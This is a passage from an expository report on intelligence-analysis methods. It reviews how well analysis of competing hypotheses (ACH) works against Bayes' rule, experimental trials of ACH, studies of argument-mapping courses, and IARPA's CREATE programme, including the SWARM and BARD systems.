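given B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.026

The evidence favours A by a ratio of 2.5, so an analyst who thought A and B equally likely beforehand should now prefer A. Heuer's rule gives the right answer only if a rating of −2 means something close to a refutation. For example, if the fifth item has a probability of only 0.01 under A, the evidence favours B by a ratio of 4.

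Adding all the ratings, positive and negative, usually comes closer to Bayes' rule, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In this example, A would total 6 and B would total 0.

The totals also depend on how readily an analyst uses the extreme ratings. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against one hypothesis and that three other items count more strongly against its rival. Each rates the five items −1, so the first hypothesis totals −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely and gives the rival −6, so he prefers the first hypothesis. The second gives the rival two ratings of −2 and one of −1, which makes a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, gives the rival −3, and prefers the rival.

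A rating also doesn't show how strongly an item supports a hypothesis. In a fictional case about attacks on Iranian oil facilities, Valtorta and colleagues give one item a probability of 0.7 if the terrorists' target is a pipeline and 0.01 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 70, but their matrix marks the item with a plus sign, as it does much weaker evidence. They also note that Heuer stressed the importance of prior beliefs. ACH has no step for them, which the US National Academies list among the possible objections to the method.

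Some defenders of ACH would say that these complaints miss its purpose, which is to make analysts consider alternatives. In an online discussion in 2010, Heuer asked whether anyone really needed an experiment to show that starting with a set of hypotheses is better than weighing the pros and cons of one. He said he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't replicate how the agencies use ACH and "stick with my common sense judgment". He may well be right about starting with several hypotheses. But agencies teach the whole procedure, including the scoring, and researchers can test whether people who use it give better answers.

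### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most detailed test took place at a British intelligence organisation. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly divided 50 analysts into two groups of 25. On average, the analysts were about 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months. One group had a half-day of training in ACH and then had to use it. The other could work in any way they liked and had the training afterwards.

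Each analyst read about a captured man from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also read how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or using social media, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. They could take all of this as true. They wrote out their reasoning and then used a questionnaire to give the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

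If the characteristics are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The researchers measured each analyst's error as the average gap between these figures and the analyst's own four probabilities.

| Measure | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Average error | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Correlation of the analyst's ranking of the tribes with the correct one | 0.24 | 0.29 |
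| Correlation of the analyst's ratings of how useful each item was with its real usefulness | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The unpacking effect is largest in the first row. Two of the tribes were friendly and two were hostile. When the analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to about 1 in both groups. They made the error when they had to divide the same total among four tribes.

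The ACH users did slightly worse on both coherence and error, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plausible range for the difference in average error runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. The trial therefore gives no sign that ACH improves analysts' accuracy, but it doesn't establish that ACH harms it.

The one clear difference favours ACH, whose users were much better at judging which of the twelve characteristics would help to identify the man's tribe. Rating every item against every hypothesis probably taught them this, but they didn't turn it into better probabilities. In the group without ACH, people who judged usefulness well also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). Among ACH users there was almost no such relationship (−0.10). One reason may be that nearly all of them judged usefulness fairly well, so there was little variation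 to correlate with their errors. Another may be that ACH gives them a poor way to combine what they have learned.

But only 5 of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as Heuer recommends, while 19 also counted consistent evidence. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched it. The trial therefore tests ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, and it can't show how well the official scoring rule works.

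The ACH users were also less likely to use the sizes of the tribes. Only 3 did, compared with 13 in the other group. Of those who gave a conclusion, 9 of the 25 ACH users and 8 of the 24 others picked the right tribe. Somebody choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time.

An analyst who ignored all the information and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of 0.135, lower than either group's. Copying the population figures would have given an average error of 0.095.

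The experiment used a single, artificial problem, in which the evidence came with exact percentages and a guarantee that it was true, as real evidence doesn't. The researchers reply that real cases are harder, and that they see no reason why ACH should help there when it didn't help here. This is a reasonable expectation, but they didn't test it. The task also left out coming up with hypotheses, the part of ACH that Heuer's defence relies on. The analysts received a complete list, and nearly everyone in both groups considered all four hypotheses. ACH might help analysts who have to think of the rival hypotheses themselves, but this experiment couldn't detect that.

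### Other trials

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Folker found in 1999 that ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004; published in a journal as Lehner et al., 2008), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. They asked 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, whether a loading error, static electricity or sabotage by a crew member caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship *Iowa*. The participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured the loading error and sabotage, but the researchers judged that the full set favoured static electricity.

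Neither group was persuaded by the static electricity hypothesis. The ACH users raised their confidence in it from 23% to 32%, while the others lowered theirs from 30% to 29%, but the difference was not significant. In both groups, people rated new evidence as stronger when it supported what they already believed. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation between confidence in a hypothesis and later ratings of evidence for it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among former and current analysts, ACH made no significant difference.

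The result for the inexperienced volunteers comes from comparing only seven people with five. The people without ACH also rated the evidence after reaching their conclusions, whereas the ACH users rated it as they read. Nobody has settled why the *Iowa*'s gun turret exploded, so the experiment can't show whether ACH led to more accurate conclusions.

In a later and larger trial, Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH did not differ from the others in how guilty they thought the suspect was, and both groups mostly chose questions that might clear him. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

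Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence that varied in reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. People who used ACH were no more coherent than those who didn't. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Neither made people more accurate or helped them deal with correlated evidence. Replacing ACH with probability theory may therefore not help, because people can misuse even a correct rule.

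Martha Whitesmith ran a separate trial of ACH and also found no benefit. She rightly notes that a study with fewer than 50 people can have enough statistical power if the effect it is looking for is large. Small trials could have missed a modest benefit from ACH, but they would probably have detected a large one. David Mandel took part in several of the trials, so it helps that Whitesmith and Maegherman's team reached similar results without him.

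Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, questioned whether analysts have the bias that ACH is supposed to cure. They gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets matrices whose ratings were already filled in. In one matrix, with "highly" consistent or inconsistent items counting double, the totals were:

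| | Consistent | Inconsistent | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 10 | 7 | +3 |

An analyst who follows ACH picks A, and one who weighs both supporting and inconsistent evidence picks B. A second matrix separated analysts who weighed both kinds from those who counted only supporting evidence. Across the two matrices, 66% of the analysts chose as if they weighed both kinds, 19% as if they counted only support, and 15% as if they counted only inconsistencies. The researchers then added information that made the evidence for the leading hypothesis less credible, which should have changed the analysts' choices. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds switched, but just a third of those who counted only inconsistencies did. That last group had only nine members, so the fraction is unreliable.

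In the same paper, 161 university staff and students judged similar evidence in one of three layouts. Of those who saw the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, 62% chose the answer that people reach by counting only supporting evidence, compared with 39% of those who saw the hypotheses in rows and 67% of those who read the evidence as text. If this result holds up, analysts could improve an ACH matrix by putting the hypotheses in rows. They would then read across all the evidence on one hypothesis at a time, which is the opposite of what Heuer intended.

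### Correcting and averaging the answers afterwards

The four-tribes experiment also showed that an agency can improve analysts' probabilities after they have given them. The first method is to adjust them to add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives four exclusive hypotheses 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. The researchers used the closest set of probabilities that adds up correctly, which here means taking 5 points off each. This correction cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each probability by the total is simpler and cut the error to 0.13.

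The second method is to average several people's answers. When the researchers corrected all 50 sets of probabilities and then averaged them, the error fell to 0.09, 61% lower than at the start. Most of the gain came from averaging just three people's answers.

These gains are real, but averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because it cancels out extreme values and pulls everything towards 25%, which happens to be a fairly good answer on this problem. An error of 0.09 is only about as good as copying out the sizes of the tribes. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts knew something. It became steadily more accurate as the researchers averaged more people, but didn't improve at all with random answers.

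The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* notes that this had helped in earlier work, but in the tribes experiment it did slightly worse than a plain average. People in the earlier experiments answered from general knowledge, so coherence may have been a sign of who knew more, whereas everybody in the tribes experiment had the same information.

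Training may also improve coherence. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) briefly taught 43 analysts how to set out and combine the information in a probability problem. Their answers afterwards were more coherent and closer to Bayes' rule. He tested them immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

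American intelligence agencies have also combined many analysts' judgments through a classified prediction market, where they trade on the outcomes of events. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from ordinary analysis on the same questions. Mandel (2019) recommends combining judgments, but thinks readers should be "somewhat skeptical" of how large the advantage was and whether it came from the wisdom of the crowd.

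### What applies to trees

ACH is not an argument map, so these trials don't show whether maps work, and nobody in the layout experiment saw a tree. The faults of ACH's scoring rule don't affect a tree, in which the analyst combines evidence by probability or by the min-max rule, but both of these methods have faults of their own.

When people judge several rival hypotheses one at a time, their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. This problem probably applies to an analyst who draws a separate tree for each rival. If her three Hakka trees give 40%, 50% and 30%, she can divide each by 120% to get 33%, 42% and 25%. But she should first check whether she has counted the same report in favour of two rivals without asking which it fits better.

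The most useful habit to borrow from ACH is rating each item of evidence against every hypothesis, which is probably the step that made its users better judges of evidence in the tribes experiment. An analyst with three trees could keep a table with a row for each item and a column for each tree, and write in each cell how probable the item would be if that hypothesis were true. She could then calculate the likelihood ratio for any two hypotheses, and an empty cell would show her a pairing she had forgotten to consider.

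A tree can also show the chain of reasoning from the evidence to the hypothesis, which, as Visser and colleagues point out, a plus sign in a matrix hides. It can also show how the hypotheses are related, which the matrix doesn't. "X committed the murder" and "X did not commit the murder" contradict each other, but "X committed the murder" and "Y committed the murder" are rivals only if there was a single murderer. An analyst who forgets that assumption may rule out a conspiracy without noticing.

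Zografistou, Visser and colleagues, in *ACH-Nav*, describe a program that lets the user switch between the argument map and the matrix for the same case. It builds the matrix from the map, and when the user points at a hypothesis in the matrix, it shows the reasoning behind that hypothesis. This mainly helps with large cases, since the map of a full intelligence case can have hundreds of boxes.

One small experiment has tested such a combination. Murukannaiah and colleagues trained 20 students to use either ordinary ACH or a version in which they also had to write out their conclusions and premises and answer critical questions about each argument. The second group covered the relevant considerations more completely, stated more of their assumptions and reasoned in a more repeatable way. Dhami and colleagues commented in 2019 that it is unclear how additions of this kind would reduce confirmation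 bias or make analysts' judgments more accurate.

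## Does training in argument mapping improve reasoning?

The analysts who used ACH in the four-tribes experiment had learned it in half a day. A university course in argument mapping usually lasts about twelve weeks, because its teachers believe reasoning improves only with a lot of practice. Many researchers have tested whether students reason better after such a course, but few used a comparison group, and there is much less published research on analysts.

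### What students do on a mapping course

In the most common exercise, the student reads a short text and maps its argument. Van Gelder (2015) describes two others in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, in which the student maps an argument of her own or turns a finished map into prose.

The best-known course ran at the University of Melbourne. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming based it on psychologist Anders Ericsson's theory of *deliberate practice*, as they explain in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (2004). Ericsson found that top performers in many fields had spent thousands of hours on exercises designed to improve particular skills, with a coach to correct them. A university can't afford a coach for every student, so the course used the Reason!Able software. Students worked through increasingly difficult exercises and compared their maps with model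 answers.

Tutors could also correct a map faster than an essay. Charles Twardy, who taught the course in its early years, found that students' most common mistake was drawing co-premises as separate reasons, which is easy to see on a map. If a student broke the Rabbit Rule, Twardy could write "RR" beside the box and she would usually work out the problem herself.

The team measured progress by giving students the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions, at the start and end of the course. In a typical question, students read that Susan and Andrew both eat out when Mark is late for dinner, then choose what must be true. The test comes in two forms, so a student doesn't take the same one twice.

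Researchers usually report the result as an *effect size*, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Among American college students, the standard deviation on this test is 4.46 points, so a gain of 2.23 points is an effect size of 0.5. That gain would move an average student ahead of about 69% of the original group.

### The Melbourne results

Of the 292 students who took part in 2002 and 2003, 232 completed both tests. Their average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4, an effect size of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94).

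The study had no control group, so van Gelder and colleagues had to estimate from earlier research how much first-year students improve in a semester anyway. They chose 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for the course, roughly what students gain over a whole degree by one estimate they cite. Other researchers have put the ordinary gain for one semester at 0.17 or 0.11, which would raise the course's estimated effect to 0.6 or 0.7. None of these baselines comes from Melbourne students who took the test in the same weeks.

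The students may also have tried harder on the second test. The better of their two scores counted for 5% of the course grade, and in 2003 the second test was part of the final exam. But the 2002 students took it in an ordinary teaching week and improved by about as much. The 2003 exam came three weeks after teaching ended, so the gains seem to have lasted at least that long.

Reason!Able recorded every action a student took, which gave the researchers a measure of practice. The 124 students with valid records spent an average of 10 hours in the program. The correlation between hours and gain was 0.31, and each extra hour was associated with about 0.18 more points. At that rate, ten hours would account for 1.8 of the 3.6 points that students gained on average. A student with no recorded practice could expect to gain the other 1.8 points, an effect size of 0.4, which is close to what the researchers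 thought students would gain without the course.

These figures fit the theory that practice produced the extra gain, but they don't prove it. Students chose how much to practise, and the keenest may have improved for other reasons. The researchers found no sign that factors such as school results or help from tutors changed the relationship, but they had this information only for the 2003 students.

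The gains might also be due to the teacher. Van Gelder devised the method, helped design the software and taught the course himself, and students often do well with an enthusiastic inventor. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy (2004) describes testing this by taking over the lectures himself, as a sceptic from Monash University with little teaching experience. By his own account he taught the first half of the course poorly, yet his students gained 0.72, about 90% of what van Gelder's had.

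So van Gelder's lecturing explains little of the gain. But he had developed the materials and still ran two of the nine tutorial groups, so Twardy's result shows only that someone else can teach the course while van Gelder is involved.

According to Twardy, independent assessments of students' essays and a second critical thinking test, which Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues (2002) report in *Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002*, also favoured the Melbourne method.

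### Pooling the studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the effect sizes from many studies, giving larger studies more weight. In a 2007 thesis, Alvarez used this method to compare how much students improve during a semester of critical thinking, philosophy, or university study in general. Van Gelder's lowest baseline, the 0.11 for general study, comes from her thesis.

He then pooled 26 studies of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. The average effect size was 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 courses where mapping was the main activity, students did a lot of homework, and the instructors were skilled mappers.

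| Comparison | Gain without mapping | Advantage of all mapping courses | Advantage of intensive mapping courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A semester at university | 0.11 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Other critical thinking courses | 0.34 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |

The second row matters more to anyone choosing a course, but it is less certain. The 0.34 comes from a separate meta-analysis of 117 studies. If some of those studies had control groups, their results exclude what students would have gained anyway, while the mapping figures include it. The real advantage of mapping over other courses would then be smaller.

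All the pooled studies compared students with themselves at the start of the course, a weakness that pooling doesn't remove. Many of the studies were also unpublished. The higher figure for intensive courses doesn't isolate the effect of mapping, because those courses also had more homework and better instructors.

Van Gelder acknowledged the main gap in the evidence in 2015, when he wrote that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a mapping course or to an otherwise similar course without maps. Universities rarely allow random assignment, and it is hard to keep two courses alike in everything but the maps. In 2021, Davies, van Gelder and colleagues still relied on the same meta-analysis for their claim that intensive mapping courses have more than twice the usual effect.

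### The Princeton seminar

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most careful study with a comparison group, which ran at Princeton University between 2013 and 2017. The researchers taught seven seminars of 15 first-year students each. In groups of two or three, the students mapped arguments from real philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors helped them. The students also spent about five and a half hours a week on written exercises and received individual comments on each set.

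The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, recruited mainly from those who had wanted to join the seminar but couldn't get a place, so the two groups should have been similarly keen. This matters because students choose their courses. *Does studying philosophy make people better thinkers*, a review of the evidence on philosophy teaching in general, concludes that much of the data can't separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of who signed up for it.

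Cullen and colleagues used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, instead of the California test. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, and the others answered 0.5 more. The researchers report an effect size of 0.71 for the difference, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

This figure is on a different scale from Melbourne's 0.80. It divides by the standard deviation of the students' *gains*, about 3 questions, whereas the Melbourne team divided by the standard deviation of *scores*. Scores on the first Princeton test had a standard deviation of 4.1, so the seminar's advantage is about 0.5 on the Melbourne scale. The seminar students had also started with lower scores, and lower-scoring students tended to improve more. After the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage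 fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or a little under 0.4 on the Melbourne scale. That is still a worthwhile gain, and not far below the 0.5 that the Melbourne team credited to its own course.

The size of the measured gain depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2013 report to IARPA by Neil Thomason and others, in which students took both the LSAT questions and the California test. Gains on the California test matched earlier results, but gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. The reason is uncertain, but Cullen and colleagues suspect the California test, because its questions don't measure one consistent skill and its two forms share some items. One of them, van der Brugge (2018), argues in her doctoral thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, that most critical thinking tests don't meet psychologists' standards for tests. Even a reliable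 test, she says, may measure little beyond intelligence or careful reading.

If the California test exaggerates gains, the pooled figures are probably too high, because most of the earlier studies used that test. The Princeton students did much better on the LSAT than those in the IARPA project, perhaps because they worked on difficult texts and had a lot of individual help.

The seminar also seems to have improved students' writing. A grader who didn't know who had written what marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students on a philosophy lecture course, all on the same topics. On nine-point scales, the seminar students averaged 6.7 for structure and 7.5 for understanding the arguments, while the lecture students averaged 5.3 and 5.8. The students didn't write comparable essays beforehand, so some of this difference may have existed already. *Improving First-Year Writing Using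 Argument Diagramming* (2015) also found a significant benefit from diagrams, which remained after controlling for several other possible causes.

Cullen and colleagues say their study can't show how much of the improvement came from the diagrams, because the comparison students had no training in analysing arguments. Students who spent the same number of hours analysing philosophy papers in prose, with help from three instructors, might have improved just as much.

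### Does the diagram do the work?

Philosophers at Monash University tried to answer this by varying what students did in the tutorials of one first-year course. *The Monash Critical Thinking Study* gives preliminary results for four semesters. Students always had a one-hour lecture and a two-hour tutorial each week, and the syllabus and lectures hardly changed. Most students took both the California test and part of the Graduate Skills Assessment (GSA), an Australian test.

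| What students did in tutorials | Students | Gain on the California test | 95% interval | Gain on the GSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping on a website that marked each step at once | 43 | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.74 | no data |
| Ordinary discussion and exercises | 65 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Mapping in Reason!Able | 41 | 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Looking for evidence against their own views | 49 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.38 | 0.06 |

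Students who mapped arguments in Reason!Able did no better on the California test than those in ordinary tutorials, and slightly worse on the GSA. The only group with a clear gain on the California test used the website, where they labelled pieces of text as conclusions or premises and immediately saw whether they were right. They spent 30 to 40 minutes a week on this, compared with an hour for the Reason!Able group.

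Both of these groups drew maps, so the difference between them suggests that instant feedback matters more than the diagram, but the evidence is weak. The groups were small and took the course in different semesters, and the differences between any of the groups are not statistically clear. The difference of 0.26 between the website and ordinary tutorials, for example, has a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6.

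Van Gelder would probably not accept the Reason!Able result as a fair test. In a 2006 blog post, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains in critical thinking skills?*, he complained that outsiders kept testing his method without its essential part, "Lots of practice", and then found smaller gains. This is a reasonable complaint about courses that add a few maps to an ordinary syllabus. It applies less to Monash, where an hour a week in the computer lab added up to about the 10 hours that Reason!Able recorded for the average Melbourne student. But the Melbourne students had a whole course built around mapping, and the software may have missed some of their group work.

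Practice on a computer may help whichever program students use. Students on a computer-assisted course at McMaster University gained half a standard deviation on the California test (Hitchcock, 2004), more than students on traditional courses but less than students on courses that combined computer exercises with essay-type assignments.

Defenders of mapping can reply that practice, feedback and diagrams are hard to separate, because the diagram makes the feedback possible. A tutor can check the logical structure of thirty maps a week, but not of thirty essays. *Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* (2022), a study of online student debates, suggests that a map also gives debaters time to think, because it keeps a record of the argument.

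If this is right, mapping lets tutors give students a lot of corrected practice in little time. Numbered lists of premises might do the same, since tutors can mark those quickly too, but none of these studies compared the two. When they published, Cullen and colleagues were running laboratory experiments to compare learning from diagrams with learning from matching prose descriptions.

### From students to analysts

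Davies and colleagues say that researchers have tested mapping courses on intelligence analysts as well as students, but give no separate results for analysts. The University of Melbourne's Hunt Lab, which studies intelligence analysis, offers agencies a course in mapping and logical writing. The lab calls mapping one of the best-established ways to teach reasoning, but its course description includes no test scores and doesn't mention a control group. An agency that wants to know how much its staff would gain therefore has to judge from the results for students.

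Analysts might well gain less than first-year students, because they are older and their work may already have taught them some of what the course teaches. An agency would also struggle to provide the same training. The Melbourne students put in somewhat under 100 hours over 12 weeks. A two-week course could come close to that total, but it would leave analysts little time to absorb corrections from one exercise before starting the next. Van Gelder adds that instructors with strong mapping skills are in short supply.

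A larger difficulty is that the courses teach only part of an analyst's job. Students mostly worked on arguments that other people had written, whereas an analyst has to build her own from scattered reports. Twardy explains that the Melbourne course left out formal probability and causal reasoning because most students first need to learn basic argument analysis. In the question about Mark's dinner, the student takes the first statement as true and works out what follows, without having to judge how likely it is that Mark was late or whether the person who said so was lying.

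The training should help an analyst working on the Hakka tree notice that her argument needs the premise that the sect *wants* chemical weapons. It would not teach her how much to believe an informant, or how to combine the probabilities of three requirements that are each 65% to 75% likely. The tests didn't measure the last two skills, so the students' gains are not evidence about them.

The case for expecting some benefit rests on transfer, the use of a skill on tasks unlike those practised. Psychologists have often found less transfer than they hoped, so van Gelder and colleagues thought it significant that their students improved on questions quite different from the mapping exercises. The Princeton result supports them, because LSAT questions are also unlike the seminar's exercises. But both tests consist of short verbal arguments. Improvement on them is some reason to expect that an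 analyst would find more of the gaps in a written assessment, though a much weaker reason to expect that her probabilities would be more accurate.

The Monash results are also discouraging about reducing bias. Students in the last group in the table practised criticising their own side and looking for evidence against it, as agencies want analysts to do. Their score on an open-mindedness questionnaire rose by 0.32, but their scores on both reasoning tests hardly changed.

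Courses and tests designed for analysts could close part of this gap. The Hunt Lab course covers probabilistic thinking, choosing the best explanation, and forecasting from several causes. In *Evaluating Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis*, the lab also describes a study that trains people to assess reasoning and then tests whether they can tell good reasoning from bad. Managers do something similar when they review draft reports. IARPA funded the work, partly to develop a way to measure whether analytic techniques improve reasoning.

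An agency could run the missing trial, since it can assign staff to courses at random more easily than a university can. Half the analysts would learn to map arguments, and the other half would do the same exercises using numbered lists, with equally skilled instructors and the same amount of feedback. Some months later, both groups would assess cases that include unreliable sources and whose answers the researchers already know.

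## Do analysts who work with maps produce better analysis?

An agency also wants to know whether an analyst who maps a case while working on it writes a better report than she would have without a map. The experiments that come closest to an answer tested either a different kind of diagram or a whole system in which diagrams were at most one part. To measure quality, some researchers had graders mark the reasoning, and others checked whether the conclusions were right.

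### Toulmin diagrams at MITRE

In 2004 Cheikes and colleagues tested Toulmin's layout at MITRE, a research company that works for the American government. Programmers were already building the layout into software for analysts, but the researchers found no controlled experiment on whether it helped people judge an argument. They recruited 22 employees from the company's interest group on intelligence analysis. Ten of the 20 who described their background had worked as analysts.

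Twelve volunteers read an article arguing that better health care in the United States can also be cheaper, and ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not last another ten years. The researchers had rewritten both articles, each about three pages long, so that they looked reasonable but had serious holes, such as not answering any objections. The volunteers rated the soundness of the argument on a five-point scale, worked through a six-page tutorial, filled in a template of Toulmin's components, and rated the argument again. If the template helps people find holes, the second rating should be lower.

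The average rating of the health care article fell by 0.6 points. This fall is only just significant, and only on a one-sided test, which assumes that ratings could not have gone up. The average rating of the Saudi article rose by 0.2, which could easily be chance. The experiment had no control group because the researchers had so few volunteers. People who read the health care article a second time without mapping it might have rated it lower too.

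The researchers had written the Saudi article to fit Toulmin's components, so the template had less to add. They suggest that the layout may help most with badly organised arguments, though two articles are too few to establish that. If they are right, the layout could help analysts, whose raw material is rarely well organised.

The volunteers' diagrams of the Saudi article had little in common. They contained from 1 to 22 grounds and ran from 98 to 1,205 words. Nine of the ten volunteers filled in the box for rebuttals, although the article contained none. The empty box may have prompted them to think of objections, as people who recommend such templates hope, but it didn't lower their opinion of the argument.

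In the second half of the experiment, 20 of the volunteers received somebody else's diagram of the article they hadn't read. They rated the argument from the diagram, then read the article and rated it again. For the Saudi article the two ratings were about the same. For the health care article, the rating from the diagram was 1.2 points lower. The researchers think it more likely that the diagrams were confusing than that they made real faults easier to see, because the readers who found them hardest to understand also marked the argument down the most. An analyst who circulates a confusing map may therefore get objections to an argument that her colleagues would have accepted in prose.

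### CREATE and the test that stopped early

IARPA put far more money into the question through its CREATE programme, which funded teams at four universities to build systems that combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing. Computerworld's *Australian unis score research funding from US spooks* reported that the University of Melbourne could receive up to $19 million and Monash University up to $14 million over four and a half years. George Mason University put its own contract at $7.4 million, and the fourth team was at Syracuse University. The technology news site GCN (2017) described several of the systems when the programme began.

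| System | University | How people work in it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Arg | George Mason | An analyst builds a tree of hypotheses and evidence with the program's help and can ask a crowd for ideas |
| SWARM | Melbourne | Members of a group write reports and improve one another's |
| BARD | Monash | A small team builds a Bayesian network and writes a report from it |
| TRACE | Syracuse | Users divide the work in a web application that offers flexible guidance |

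Co-Arg is the only one of the four built around an argument tree like the one in the Hakka example. It also draws on a crowd, so even a clear success would not have shown that the tree was responsible.

IARPA's targets required users of each team's system to beat a comparison group on quality of reasoning by an effect size of 0.25 at the end of the first phase, 0.5 after the second and 1.0 after the third. According to ExecutiveGov, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the forecasting company Good Judgment were to test the systems independently. They planned to compare people using each system with individuals using Google's office programs, a setup IARPA considered close to how analysts normally work.

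The test needed many volunteers, who received little or no payment. SciStarter, a website that recruits members of the public for research, advertised for people willing to spend two or three hours a week on it. According to *Individuals vs. BARD*, so many volunteers dropped out, whichever system they were using, that the testers stopped early without any statistically useful data. The more training a system required, the more volunteers left during the training.

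The University of Melbourne says that SWARM was the only project to be offered further funding, and IARPA gives February 2020 as the end of the programme. The four systems therefore never competed on the same problems under the same graders. Most of the evidence comes from teams studying their own systems.

### Better reports without maps

In SWARM, each member of a group can write a report on the problem. The others comment on it, edit it and score it out of 100, and the group turns the report with the highest average score into a joint one. The SWARM team calls this technique "Contending Analyses". Users write prose and don't have to draw anything.

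*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on a crowdsourcing platform with reports that analysts wrote using their organisations' usual methods. The platform reports were better reasoned, with a Cohen's d of 1.37. If the marks followed a bell curve, the average platform report would be better than about 91% of the others. This is a much larger gain than anyone has measured for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

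But the result doesn't separate the effect of the technique from the benefit of working in a group. American analysts typically work alone, and a report that several people have criticised and corrected is likely to be better than one person's draft, whatever software they use. The comparison doesn't show whether maps work, but it does show that analysts can improve their reports a great deal without them. Van Gelder had helped write some of the first mapping programs, so SWARM's use of prose wasn't due to ignorance of maps.

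The Syracuse team studied how much structure a technique should impose. In one experiment, people solved problems in a web application without help, with a technique that fixed the order of steps, or with TRACE, which let them choose their own order. The TRACE users reasoned best, though the participants were online workers with university degrees, not analysts. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018), in *User-Centered Design and Experimentation to Develop Effective Software for Evidence-Based Reasoning*, had also found light structure more effective than rigid structure.

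This result is only indirect evidence about maps. Mapping has strict rules for what counts as a reason or a co-premise, but analysts can start from the hypothesis or from a report and move boxes whenever they like. In this respect it is more like TRACE than the eight steps of ACH. The experiment doesn't show whether analysts benefited from choosing their own order or from some other feature of the program.

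### The BARD trial

The Monash team expected the independent test to fail and ran its own trial with paid participants. It recruited 256 people, mainly through social media and student groups, and randomly assigned 198 of them to 25 teams of six to nine. The other 58 worked alone.

In BARD, each team member identifies the important variables, connects them in a Bayesian network, fills in the probabilities and writes a report. Members do each step alone before seeing the others' work, then comment and revise. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, in which people exchange anonymous judgments and reconsider their own. One team member, the *facilitator*, submits the final report.

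The people working alone used Google's office programs. They had an IARPA guide to good reasoning and lessons on calculating probabilities with pen and paper, which were enough in principle to solve every problem exactly. They were therefore a stronger comparison group than ordinary analysts, who usually have no such lessons.

All participants worked on the same three problems over five weeks. Graders gave a point for each correct answer and for each observation that a thorough justification should include. The team measured the effect with *Glass' delta*, which divides the difference between the groups' mean scores by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone.

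| Problem | Main difficulty | Glass' delta |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | An introductory problem | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | Explaining away | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Two items of evidence that depend on each other | 1.4 |

Teams using BARD earned 41% of the available points on average, and individuals earned 17%. The graders didn't know who wrote each report, but BARD gives its reports a recognisable layout. To check whether the layout swayed the graders, the researchers disguised 30 reports to look like the other group's and found no effect on the marks. About half the people in each group dropped out before the end. The researchers argue that this probably didn't inflate the result much, since the weaker members of a BARD team had little influence on its report.

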